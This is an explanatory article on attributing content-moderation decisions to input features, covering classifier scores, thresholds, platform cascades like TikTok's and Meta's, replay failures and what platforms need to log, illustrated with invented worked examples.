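# Attributing Content Moderation Decisions to Input Features in Deployed Black-Box Classifiers

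## What a moderation classifier does and what attribution means

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules about what its users may post. A classifier is a program that takes in a post and returns a score for how strongly it resembles forbidden content. The platform deletes the post, hides it or leaves it alone based partly on that score. Large platforms use software for much of their moderation, mainly because of the volume of posts. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for "toxicity", handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

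Classifiers err by over-moderating (acting on content the rules allow) or under-moderating (failing to act on content the rules forbid). A person whose post was removed, or someone who has to defend the removal, will want to know what in the post produced the high score. Feature attribution techniques give each part of the post, such as a word, a number for how much it contributed to that score.

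### From a post to a decision

Suppose a user posts the comment "Calling migrants vermin is wrong," and a platform's classifier scores it 0.80. The platform removes every comment that scores 0.70 or more, so it removes this one, although the user was condemning the insult.

Several steps lie between the text and the removal. Software first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A neural network passes these lists through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, mixing information from neighbouring tokens as it goes, until one number z is left. In a common design a last function, the sigmoid, squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

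score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and the invented comment's score of 0.80 corresponds to a z of about 1.39. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, works this way. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares seven classifiers, including Detoxify, on online comments. All seven take only the comment's text as input, not the message it replies to.

An outsider who queries such a system gets very little back. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a tutorial for developers, the sample comment receives a toxicity score of 0.9 out of 1.0. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes the score as the perceived impact of a text on a conversation, and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the score measures neither the severity of a comment nor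 agreement among the people who labelled the training data, so 0.80 does not mean that 80% of readers would object. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real comment section resembles.

Whoever deploys the classifier sets the threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* lists 0.8 as the default for Coral's comment software. Detoxify's usual threshold is 0.6, and researchers who use Perspective have often used 0.7 with little justification. A comment that scores 0.75 would therefore appear normally under Coral's default but count as toxic in many research papers.

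A score above the threshold can lead to different actions. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Other platforms add age barriers, block posts in some countries or attach warning labels, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services. Explaining a removal therefore requires explaining the score, the threshold and the rules that turn scores into actions.

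### The invented comment and its three features

The mistake in the example is common. Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and the comment mentions an insult in order to reject it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on replies that human experts had written to hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of these replies as hateful, and the language model GPT-4 flagged about 9%. Newer models may well do better. The more lasting result is that GPT-4's errors were tied to confusing mention with use. Across replies to hate speech and to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 16% of the ones where it had mistaken mention for use, and under 5% of the others.

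That pattern makes it easy to suggest explanations for the invented comment's score, but it does not show which is correct. The score may be mainly due to "vermin", or it may be mainly due to "migrants", since Hartmann and colleagues found in the 2025 audit that commercial services frequently rely on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The word "wrong", which is essential to the sentence's meaning for a human reader, may have lowered the score a lot or hardly at all.

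The comment's three features are the words "migrants" (A), "vermin" (B) and "wrong" (C). A feature is any part of the input that gets its own share of the explanation. It might be a region in an image, or a signal such as the account's age in a decision about an account. Whoever runs the analysis chooses the features. Here, "Calling" and "is" stay in place and receive no share.

### Why nobody can look the reason up

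An old-fashioned word filter checks comments against a list of forbidden words, and the matching entry is the reason for a removal. A neural network has no such list, and nobody writes rules for it about particular words or topics. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how such a model learns, not what it learns. Training adjusts the network's weights (roughly 110 million in the BERT model that Detoxify builds on) until its scores fit the labels that human annotators gave to example comments.

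*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains why searching a network for a neuron that detects dehumanising insults mostly fails. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as do the larger components called attention heads. A network can also pick up cues that no person would think to look for. Some image models recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Even engineers who can see all of a classifier's weights therefore still have to work out, by experiment or calculation, why a comment scored 0.80.

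### Attribution, and two ways for it to be good

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features. For the invented comment an attribution is three numbers, one each for "migrants", "vermin" and "wrong". Many methods require the numbers to add up:

φ_A + φ_B + φ_C = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is the classifier, x is the comment as posted, and f(x) is 0.80. The comparison input x′ is the comment with each of the three features replaced by a blank or a neutral word. A positive φ_B means that "vermin" raised the score, and a negative φ_C means that "wrong" lowered it. One equation is not enough to determine three unknowns, so each method adds its own rules for dividing the total.

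Explanation is broader than attribution. It also covers, for example, similar comments from the training data or the smallest rewording that would have kept the comment online.

A convincing attribution can still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the platform tells the author that "vermin" triggered the removal. Nearly everyone would find that plausible, but if most of the score came from "migrants", the explanation is unfaithful, and an engineer who trusts it will fix the wrong thing.

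Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and need no explanation. The check has to come from the model's behaviour, but which behaviour to check is open to dispute. An evaluator can remove the words that the attribution ranks highest and check that the score drops sharply, or keep only those words and check that the score barely changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They treat faithfulness as a requirement that leaves some choices open, and they want evaluators to justify those choices for their setting.

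### One decision or a general tendency

Explaining why the classifier scored one comment at 0.80 requires different evidence from explaining how it treats comments that quote insults in general. The 20% error rate for Perspective is evidence about the general question. It gives the person who wrote the invented comment good reason to be suspicious, but it cannot show which word mattered in their own case.

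Averaging many single-case attributions does not close the gap either. The word "wrong" might lower the score in a condemnation and raise it in "you're wrong, idiot", and over thousands of comments the two effects could cancel to nearly zero. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on 100 sentences, which studied features inside a language model instead of words. Attributions computed for each sentence kept information about the direction of a feature's effect, and averaging destroyed it. But the per-sentence attributions had no real advantage in identifying which active features mattered most. The case for explaining decisions one at a time is therefore strongest where direction matters, as it does for a word like "wrong".

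### Who asks, and what they can see

How much someone can learn about a removal depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the usual levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, for example submitting the invented comment, reading 0.80, then submitting it again without "vermin". White-box access opens up the weights, the internal activations and the gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, source code and deployment details.

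The person who wrote a comment usually has less than black-box access. They see the comment and a notice, but no score. Some jurisdictions require the notice to include a reason. Posting variants to see which ones stay up is a poor substitute for querying the classifier, since each attempt shows only the decision and may bring another penalty.

The reviewer of the appeal sees the comment and perhaps its score, which Coral's software displays to moderators, but not which words produced that score. Reviewers can correct the mistake without an attribution, because they judge the comment against the rules and can see from reading it that it condemns the insult. An attribution could help them recognise a recurring fault in the classifier. A plausible but unfaithful one could also lead them to uphold a wrong removal. How often people review appeals is changing. According to Meta's *Transforming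 content enforcement with AI* (2026), users can still appeal, and people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. But Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all'intelligenza artificiale*, drawing on the Guardian's interviews with employees, reports that human review seems to have become harder to obtain. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had already handed about half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025.

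The platform's engineer is in the best position to attribute a decision, at least where the company built its own classifier, because the engineer can inspect the weights, training data, threshold and logs. Many sites rent a classifier instead. Their engineers know the threshold and the rules, which they set, but have only black-box access to the model. Four of the five services in the 2025 audit did not disclose even what type of model they run.

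Outside auditors, such as academics or journalists, seldom get more than black-box access, and researchers disagree about how useful it is. Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, that an auditor cannot study a system's parts separately, and that explanations from queries alone are often unreliable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that querying gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, and treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs. For a question as narrow as "what happens to the score without this word?", the second position seems right, because a query answers it directly. But the answer applies only to the system queried, so an auditor who tests a public scoring service learns nothing about the threshold, extra rules or human reviewers that a particular platform adds to it.

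### Limits of mathematics, cost and access

Attribution runs into obstacles that call for quite different remedies, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

Some limits on attribution are mathematical. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as which input to use for comparison or what it means for a word to be absent. These choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Neither more computing power nor full access to the weights removes this kind of disagreement, but asking a narrower question and stating the assumptions openly helps.

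The Shapley value, a well-known attribution, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Computing it exactly requires a score for every combination of features present and absent, which means 8 scores for three features and 1,048,576 for twenty. At one request per second, Perspective's rate limit during the 2025 audit, a single comment with twenty features would take about twelve days. Estimates need far fewer queries, but the auditors' runs of SHAP, a family of such estimates, still took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and for Microsoft's service. Spending more money, waiting longer or sampling more efficiently will ease this limit.

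None of them helps without access to the model that made the decision. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A query today may therefore test a different model from the one that removed the post. Jigsaw will shut the service down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying the system. The archive is of limited use for attribution, because the method needs scores for altered texts that nobody posted, such as the invented comment with "vermin" blanked out, and only a working copy of the model can produce those scores.

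## Reconstructing the system that made the decision

In the invented example, one classifier scored a comment at 0.80, and one threshold determined whether it was removed. Large platforms seldom work that simply. They may remove a post because it matched a copy of banned content, because it contained a blocked link, because a court ordered its removal, or because two models' outputs and the account's history together satisfied a rule. An analyst who can query a classifier can mask words and record score changes in every one of these cases. The results will look equally plausible each time, but in several of these cases they will have nothing to do with the removal. The first task is therefore to find out which components processed the post, in what order, and which of them made the difference between keeping and removing it.

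People inside the company may not know either. Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's interviews with Meta employees, describes a mix of large language models and older filtering and classification algorithms. One employee told the Guardian that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the systems rank and classify posts, which makes the reasons for some decisions extremely hard to find. This account comes from one anonymous employee, but it fits what Meta has published about its systems.

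### The parts of a production system

Platforms remove some posts without judging what they mean, by comparing new uploads with banks of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of images and videos that broke the rules before. According to Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026), the company has used PhotoDNA and similar software since 2011 to find identical or nearly identical copies of known child abuse material. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also discusses Meta's "Media Matching Service banks" in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. When a post matches a bank, the useful explanation is the matching entry and why someone added it. If that person made a mistake, it affects every later copy, and analysing the copy's pixels won't reveal it.

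Near-matches are harder, as Meta illustrates with three pictures: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a version in which two changed words make the headline accurate. A strict matcher misses the screenshot, while a loose one also removes the accurate version because the two changed words hardly affect its similarity to the banned original.

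Links work in much the same way, except that the removal can come long after the post. Once Meta has blocked a link to a site with child abuse material, it searches for existing posts, comments and ads that contain the link and deletes them. A post can therefore disappear because of a new entry on a list of blocked links, with no change to the post or to any classifier.

Filters that take little compute then determine how much of the remaining content gets a closer look. In May 2025, the public radio station WYSU (2025) carried a report that Meta was using language models to screen out posts it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so that human reviewers could concentrate on the others. Such a filter doesn't remove posts, but reviewers can remove only the posts it passes on to them, so it belongs in the explanation of a removal.

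Models for text, images and video score what is left, and their input may extend well beyond the post. Meta now uses a language model to look for "signposting", harmless-looking ads that covertly direct people to illegal material elsewhere, and it also analyses where an ad leads. If the destination page drove the decision, an attribution restricted to the ad's words and pictures would leave out the input that mattered most.

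Account signals cause a different difficulty. In its March 2026 announcement, Meta (2026) gives the example of an account accessed from a new location, followed by changes to the password and then the profile. Each event looks harmless alone, but Meta's AI system recognised the combination as a takeover. Because this effect is an interaction, there may be no good answer to how much the new location contributed by itself.

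Rules combine these outputs. Some of Meta's rules use classifiers, AI models and other signals together, and sometimes the written policy itself requires a combination. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company will remove QAnon and Antifa content when the same content also contains signs of a threat. An explanation of a removal under that rule has to account for both findings, and showing which words identified the post as QAnon content would explain only one of them.

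Human review is the last stage, and only some posts reach it. Meta orders its review queue by severity, likelihood of a violation and virality, which is how quickly people are sharing the post. Two identical posts can therefore get different outcomes because only one spread fast enough to reach a reviewer. When a person made the final decision, the classifier's score explains why the post was in the queue but not why the person decided as they did. A language model may also have informed the decision. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes a January announcement in which Meta said it had begun using language models for a "second opinion" on some content before enforcement.

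Finally, some decisions do not originate in moderation. When a court orders a removal, there is no classifier score to attribute to input features. Arab 48 reports that Meta told the Guardian most of its account removals in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules. According to its integrity reports, Meta restricted over 27 million pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram under local laws in the second half of 2025, partly through automatic blocks in Indonesia.

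### TikTok's two-stage cascade

The best public description of how such parts fit together comes from TikTok. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day. Running a large multimodal language model (one that processes images as well as text) on every video would cost too much, so a model that is cheaper to run, the router, selects the videos that the large model, the ranker, will process.

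The router turns each new video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for videos with similar content. It then compares this embedding with those of a bank of "seed" videos, which TikTok chose as representative of high-risk content. A clustering algorithm picks some seeds from near the centres of clusters, and human annotators pick others. A video that resembles the seeds closely enough goes on to the ranker. TikTok can adapt the router to a new kind of violation by adding seeds, without labelling a training set.

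The ranker is LLaVA, an open multimodal model, built here on the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B. TikTok fine-tuned it on 300,000 examples, a third of them moderation cases with labels and the rest video captions and questions about images. It receives visual features from the video and a prompt asking about a violation, and it produces a single token, Yes or No. The platform does not simply act on the token. It takes the raw numbers (logits) that the model assigned to the two tokens and converts them into a score:

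score = e^(z_Yes) / (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No))

This is the sigmoid function from the first section, with z = z_Yes − z_No. For the platform's purposes, the language model is therefore an ordinary classifier with a score and a threshold.

In live tests on 12 types of violation, the cascade increased the volume of automatic actions by 41.27% on average, and adding the ranker improved the whole system's precision, the share of actions that were correct, by 19.16%. The router filtered out 97.5% of traffic, and the cascade cost 1.5% as much to run as the ranker would have cost on everything. On a test set of 50,000 videos, the best version of the ranker reached an F1 score of 61.29%, against 36.81% for a conventional multimodal classifier. F1 combines precision with the share of violations caught. However, the test set came from the router's output, so it contains none of the violations that the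 router missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss violations.

The most important figure for attribution is probably the 97.5% of new videos that stop at the router and never get a ranker score. If TikTok left a harmful video up, the explanation is therefore quite likely its similarity to the seeds. In that case, analyzing the large model would not explain the decision, because the model never ran on the video. A removed video had to pass both stages, so it needs an explanation of both. Part of that explanation is the choice of seeds, since the same video might have stayed up if TikTok had never added a particular seed.

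The ranker's moderation training examples match the mix of videos that come out of the router. If an analyst masks half of a video and feeds the rest straight into the ranker, the input may be unlike any of those examples, and the router might have stopped it anyway.

The system also has a rule for combining labels. The best-performing prompts ask separately whether a video shows a specific problem and whether the platform should act on it, and TikTok tested several ways of merging the two probabilities. The choice barely affected overall accuracy. The area under the precision-recall curve, a standard summary of classifier quality, stayed between 68.67% and 68.83%. But the choice can change the decision on a single video. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.70, taking the maximum gives 0.6, and the video stays up. Taking the union, which is the probability that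 at least one label applies if the two are independent, gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the video comes down.

The same score can trigger a quite different action, as it does at Pinterest. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model that scores only the "grey zone" of items that cheaper models could not settle. The model detects one kind of low-quality content and computes its score from a Yes and a No token, using the same formula as TikTok's. But an item at or above the threshold goes to a human reviewer, and an item below it passes. After deployment, the share of grey-zone items that passed automatically rose from 20.48% to 41.99%. In this system, a score of 0.95 explains why an item went to a reviewer, but the reviewer decided what happened to it next.

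### A word that only the router responds to

A hypothetical platform has a cascade like TikTok's, in which both stages also use a video's caption as input. The router passes videos with a similarity of 0.80 or more to the ranker, and the platform removes those that the ranker scores 0.70 or more. After the platform removes a video, an analyst masks a single word in its caption and reruns both stages.

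| | Cutoff | Original caption | One word masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router similarity | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| Ranker score | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Decision | | remove | keep | reversed |

Without the word, the video would have stayed up, because the router would not have sent it to the ranker. But leave-one-out on the ranker gives the word only 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, so an analyst with access to the ranker alone would call the word irrelevant. The live system would never have produced the 0.94 in the table, which the analyst got by bypassing the router.

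The remedy is to attribute the decision of the whole cascade. Write r(x) for the router's similarity and s(x) for the ranker's score, and let

D(x) = 1 if r(x) ≥ 0.80 and s(x) ≥ 0.70, and D(x) = 0 otherwise.

With the word D is 1 and without it D is 0, so leave-one-out on D gives the word the full value of 1.

The video cleared the router's cutoff by only 0.01, so any change that lowers its similarity by more than that would also reverse the decision. Removing any of several other words might do this, as might cropping the picture differently or deleting one seed video. Each of these changes would get a leave-one-out value of 1, so that value does not identify a single reason for the decision. A word can also have a large ranker attribution without affecting the outcome. If removing a word lowers the ranker's score from 0.95 to 0.75 but leaves the router's output unchanged, its ranker attribution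 is twenty times that of the first word, yet the decision stays the same.

Writing down the margins before computing any attributions is helpful. Here they are 0.01 at the router and 0.25 at the ranker, which suggests that a small edit could matter at the router. A platform's engineer can read both margins from the logs. An outsider who submits altered videos and sees only whether they stay up could discover that the word matters, but not that the router was responsible.

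### Meta's systems in late 2026

The components of these systems are changing quickly, and Meta is the largest documented case. In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would move content enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta will deploy each tool only once it has consistently outperformed the existing methods. Meta said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, made over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

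The change also affects human review. Language models had already taken over half of review requests, and Meta aimed to raise that share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. A log entry of "sent for review" therefore no longer implies that a person read the post.

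Meta's newer figures show some gains but many remaining errors. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. It puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines this as the estimated share of content it acted on that broke the rules, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in one quarter of 2025. That error rate is far lower mainly because the denominator includes the enormous number of posts nobody would think of removing. The 91% is more relevant to someone whose post has already been removed, but it covers decisions by both people and software, so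 we cannot tell from it how often the language models err.

In November employees told the Guardian that the new systems often miss nuance and remove content they should not, especially in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both claims could be true, since the systems could do better on average but worse in some languages or on some subjects. Outside guidance is still being prepared, and the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced in October that research for it had begun.

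Anyone reconstructing a decision from this period has to date it carefully. Meta runs its older classifiers alongside language models, and it has changed which language model it uses. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two similar posts removed a few months apart in 2026 may have gone through models from different companies.

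### Why a later query can test a different system

Replaying a decision means running the original input through the original system again and getting the original result. It makes sense to alter the input and see what changes only after the replay succeeds. Replays can fail in several ways, most of which still produce normal-looking scores.

Silent retraining is the best documented. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports the rescoring of Perspective's prompts mentioned earlier. The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of about 100,000 text snippets that Perspective had scored before September 2020 and that were scored again in February 2023. The number of prompts above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (not 49%, as the paper's text gives), although 232 prompts went from non-toxic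 to toxic. The dataset was built to include 25,000 full snippets that scored 0.75 or more, and only 5,228 still did in 2023. A comment that Perspective scored at 0.80 in 2020 might well have been under every common threshold by 2023, and an attribution computed then would have explained a score too low to trigger moderation.

The changes can also happen quickly. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in a benchmark that had been running for only about six months, and one model moved from 35th to 23rd place even though its outputs had not changed. A researcher could not correct the old scores by subtracting a constant, because scores shifted by different amounts for texts from different sources. For benchmarks, they recommend a fixed control set of texts that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. An analyst can similarly keep some texts with dated scores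 and rescore them before each attribution. The analyst should test the disputed post first, and the replay has failed if the post no longer gets its original score. A matching score is encouraging but not conclusive, since two versions of a model can agree on the original post and disagree about it with "vermin" blanked out.

Truncation is easier to overlook. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, and its published documentation did not mention this, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Suppose a 600-character comment has an insult at character 560. Leave-one-out correctly gives the insult an attribution of exactly 0, because the model never received it. An auditor who does not know about the limit would conclude that the classifier does not treat the insult as toxic. The limit can also distort the attributions of earlier words. Deleting a 12-character word near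 the beginning pulls 12 new characters into the window, so the change in score combines the effect of the deleted word with that of the new text. Replacing the word with something of equal length avoids this problem. An auditor can test for truncation by adding an obvious insult to the end of a long polite text and checking whether the score changes.

Leaving out context that the system used causes errors in the reconstruction. Perspective gave a text the same score wherever it appeared, so the comment alone was its complete input. Newer systems may use much more. Meta, for example, analyses profile details and posting patterns to detect impersonation. If an analyst replays only the text of a post through such a system, the input has changed before the analyst masks anything. Some context also disappears over time, because linked pages change and people delete the messages that a comment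 was replying to.

Thresholds and rules can change even when the model stays the same. If the platform that removed the invented comment later raised its threshold from 0.70 to 0.85, a replay would return the same score of 0.80 but no removal. The attributions for the score would still hold, but whether the comment would have stayed up without "vermin" depends on the old threshold, which the replay does not show. Pinterest sets its threshold to keep missed violations under a target rate, so it may need a new threshold when the model or what people post changes.

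Sometimes a malfunction caused the original decision. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company's integrity reports call a very brief period. A post removed during that period would probably pass if resubmitted now. Analyzing its wording in the repaired system could not reveal why it was removed.

### What a platform has to log

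Every one of these failures is a limit of access in the first instance, but unlike most such limits it can become permanent. If the platform did not keep the necessary records at the time, its own engineers cannot replay the decision later. Pinterest's system offers a useful starting point. For each item Gao and colleagues record the model version, the score, the threshold, the route through the system and the approximate time, along with the outcome of any review and whether that review came from an escalation or a random audit. They designed this log for evaluating, debugging and retraining the model, and it keeps summaries of an item's context. Replaying a single decision takes more than that:

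- the exact input to every stage, after any truncation, including the prompt, the video frames, the earlier messages, the account signals and the contents of linked pages
- the version of every model, tokenizer and prompt template, together with a stored copy that still runs, since a version number is of little use once the company has deleted the weights
- the state of every seed bank, hash bank and list of blocked links, and the entry that matched
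- every stage's score without rounding, and a note of which stages did not run
- the thresholds in force, and the rules that combined the scores and chose the action
- the time and type of the action, and the policy or legal order behind it
- the reviewer's decision, what the reviewer could see, and whether the reviewer was a person or a language model

Rounding belongs on this list because it can hide why a decision changed. In the cascade example, a log that kept one decimal place would show a router similarity of 0.8 both with and without the masked word, so the reversal of the decision would look inexplicable.

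Keeping all of this for every post would be expensive and would require storing sensitive material that users expect the platform to have deleted. A platform could keep full records only for the posts it acted on and a random sample of those it left alone. For the rest of the 97.5% of videos that a router like TikTok's filters out, it could store just the similarity score, the closest seed, and the versions of the router and the seed bank. These would take up little space and would be enough to show how close a video came to further review.

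## Choosing the question, the features and the comparison input

Suppose the replay works and the invented comment "Calling migrants vermin is wrong" scores 0.80 again. An analyst can now change the comment and see how the score changes. But "which word caused the removal?" still has several correct answers, depending on what "caused" means, what counts as one feature, and what replaces a feature that the analyst takes out. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published explanation methods all simulate removing features but differ in how they remove them, which output they examine and how they summarize the effects. Anyone who runs such a tool with its default settings has made these choices, perhaps without noticing.

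### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

Three features give eight versions of the comment, few enough to score them all. A mask token replaces each absent feature. This token is a placeholder from the model's vocabulary that marks a hidden word. The scores are invented, and the threshold is still 0.70.

| Words present | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | keep |
| migrants (A) | 0.20 | keep |
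| vermin (B) | 0.40 | keep |
| wrong (C) | 0.05 | keep |
| migrants, vermin (AB) | 0.90 | remove |
| migrants, wrong (AC) | 0.15 | keep |
| vermin, wrong (BC) | 0.35 | keep |
| all three (ABC) | 0.80 | remove |

Masking "migrants" lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.35, and masking "vermin" lowers it to 0.15. The comment stays up if either word is masked, so both were necessary for the removal. Neither was sufficient alone, but together they were, with or without "wrong". Masking "wrong" raises the score to 0.90, so that word counted in the user's favour, but not enough to keep the comment up.

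Leave-one-out can overstate how much a word added to the score. It gives "migrants" 0.45, "vermin" 0.65 and "wrong" −0.10. The first two values add up to 1.10, but masking both words lowers the score by only 0.75, because leave-one-out counts their joint effect in full for each word. The Shapley value divides that effect between them.

Necessity and sufficiency can also be matters of degree. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both over a collection of variants of the input:

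sufficiency = P(outcome | feature present)

necessity = P(feature present | outcome)

If the eight rows of the table count equally, "vermin" and "migrants" each have a necessity of 1, because each appears in both removed versions, and a sufficiency of 0.5, because the platform removes two of the four versions that contain each word. "Wrong" has a sufficiency of 0.25, which is the removal rate for the whole table, so its presence doesn't help predict whether the platform removes the comment. A different set of variants would give different numbers.

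The distinction between necessity and sufficiency matters for finding bias. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give the example "I hate women". A good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as fairly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, since merely mentioning women is not hateful. They trained six classifiers and measured both quantities on openly hateful test sentences. In two of them, the word "Muslims" had almost the same average SHAP value (0.39 and 0.37), but its sufficiency was 0.82 in one and 0.41 in the other. The classifier with the higher sufficiency flagged 78% of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims, while the other flagged 22%. An auditor who had only the SHAP values would have thought the two about equally biased. The test sentences came from templates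 and all six classifiers were BERT models, so the exact figures may not carry over to a live platform, but a single attribution score will still be ambiguous there.

### Score, log-odds or decision

Even with a single classifier and threshold, a feature can matter a great deal to the score and not at all to the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, construct a small example with three features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

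score = x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃

The system acts when the score is 1 or more. With all three features present, the score is 22, and x₃ has the largest Shapley value, 10, compared with 6 for each of the others. But x₃ can never change the decision, because it adds nothing when x₁ and x₂ are both absent, and when either is present the score is already at least 1 without it. A platform that named x₃ as the main reason for a removal would therefore mislead the user, even though x₃ contributes the most to the score.

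Attributing the decision instead, coded as 1 for action and 0 for none, correctly gives x₃ zero and the other two features 0.5 each. Those two would also get 0.5 each if the score were x₁ × x₂, but users of the two systems need different advice. In the original system a user has to drop both features to avoid action, while in the other dropping either is enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore prefer to report sets of features. A set qualifies if replacing all of it changes the decision and replacing only part of it does not. The invented comment has two such sets, "migrants" alone and "vermin" alone. A comment with two separate insults, each bad enough for removal, has one set containing both, and leave-one-out on the decision would give each insult zero.

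Most people who ask about a removal want to know why the classifier's score crossed the threshold. Watson and colleagues make this point about loans, where an applicant wants to know why their credit score is below 700, not why it has its exact value.

Engineers often prefer a third output, the log-odds, which is the z of the first section:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

The sigmoid compresses differences near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 and a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 are both 0.04 in score, but 1.65 and 0.16 in log-odds. A word in a comment that scores 0.99 can therefore look unimportant just because the score is near its ceiling. If the service rounds the score to 1.00, the log-odds can't be recovered.

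The choice of scale also changes how much of an effect counts as an interaction. With all three words masked, the score is 0.05. Unmasking only "migrants" adds 0.15, and unmasking only "vermin" adds 0.35. Adding both effects to the starting score predicts 0.55 for the pair, which is below the threshold, while adding them in log-odds predicts 0.76, which is above it. The actual score is 0.90. From the same four queries, an analyst who adds scores would conclude that the removal depended on an interaction, and one who adds log-odds would conclude that the separate effects were enough.

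In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) computed Shapley values for very simple models with two independent features. Which feature matters most, and even whether a feature pushed the output up or down, can depend on whether the output explained is the log-odds, the probability or the decision, so an attribution is incomplete unless the output is specified. Shapley values for the decision also jump at the threshold, so two almost identical inputs can get very different explanations.

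### Tokens, words, regions and signals

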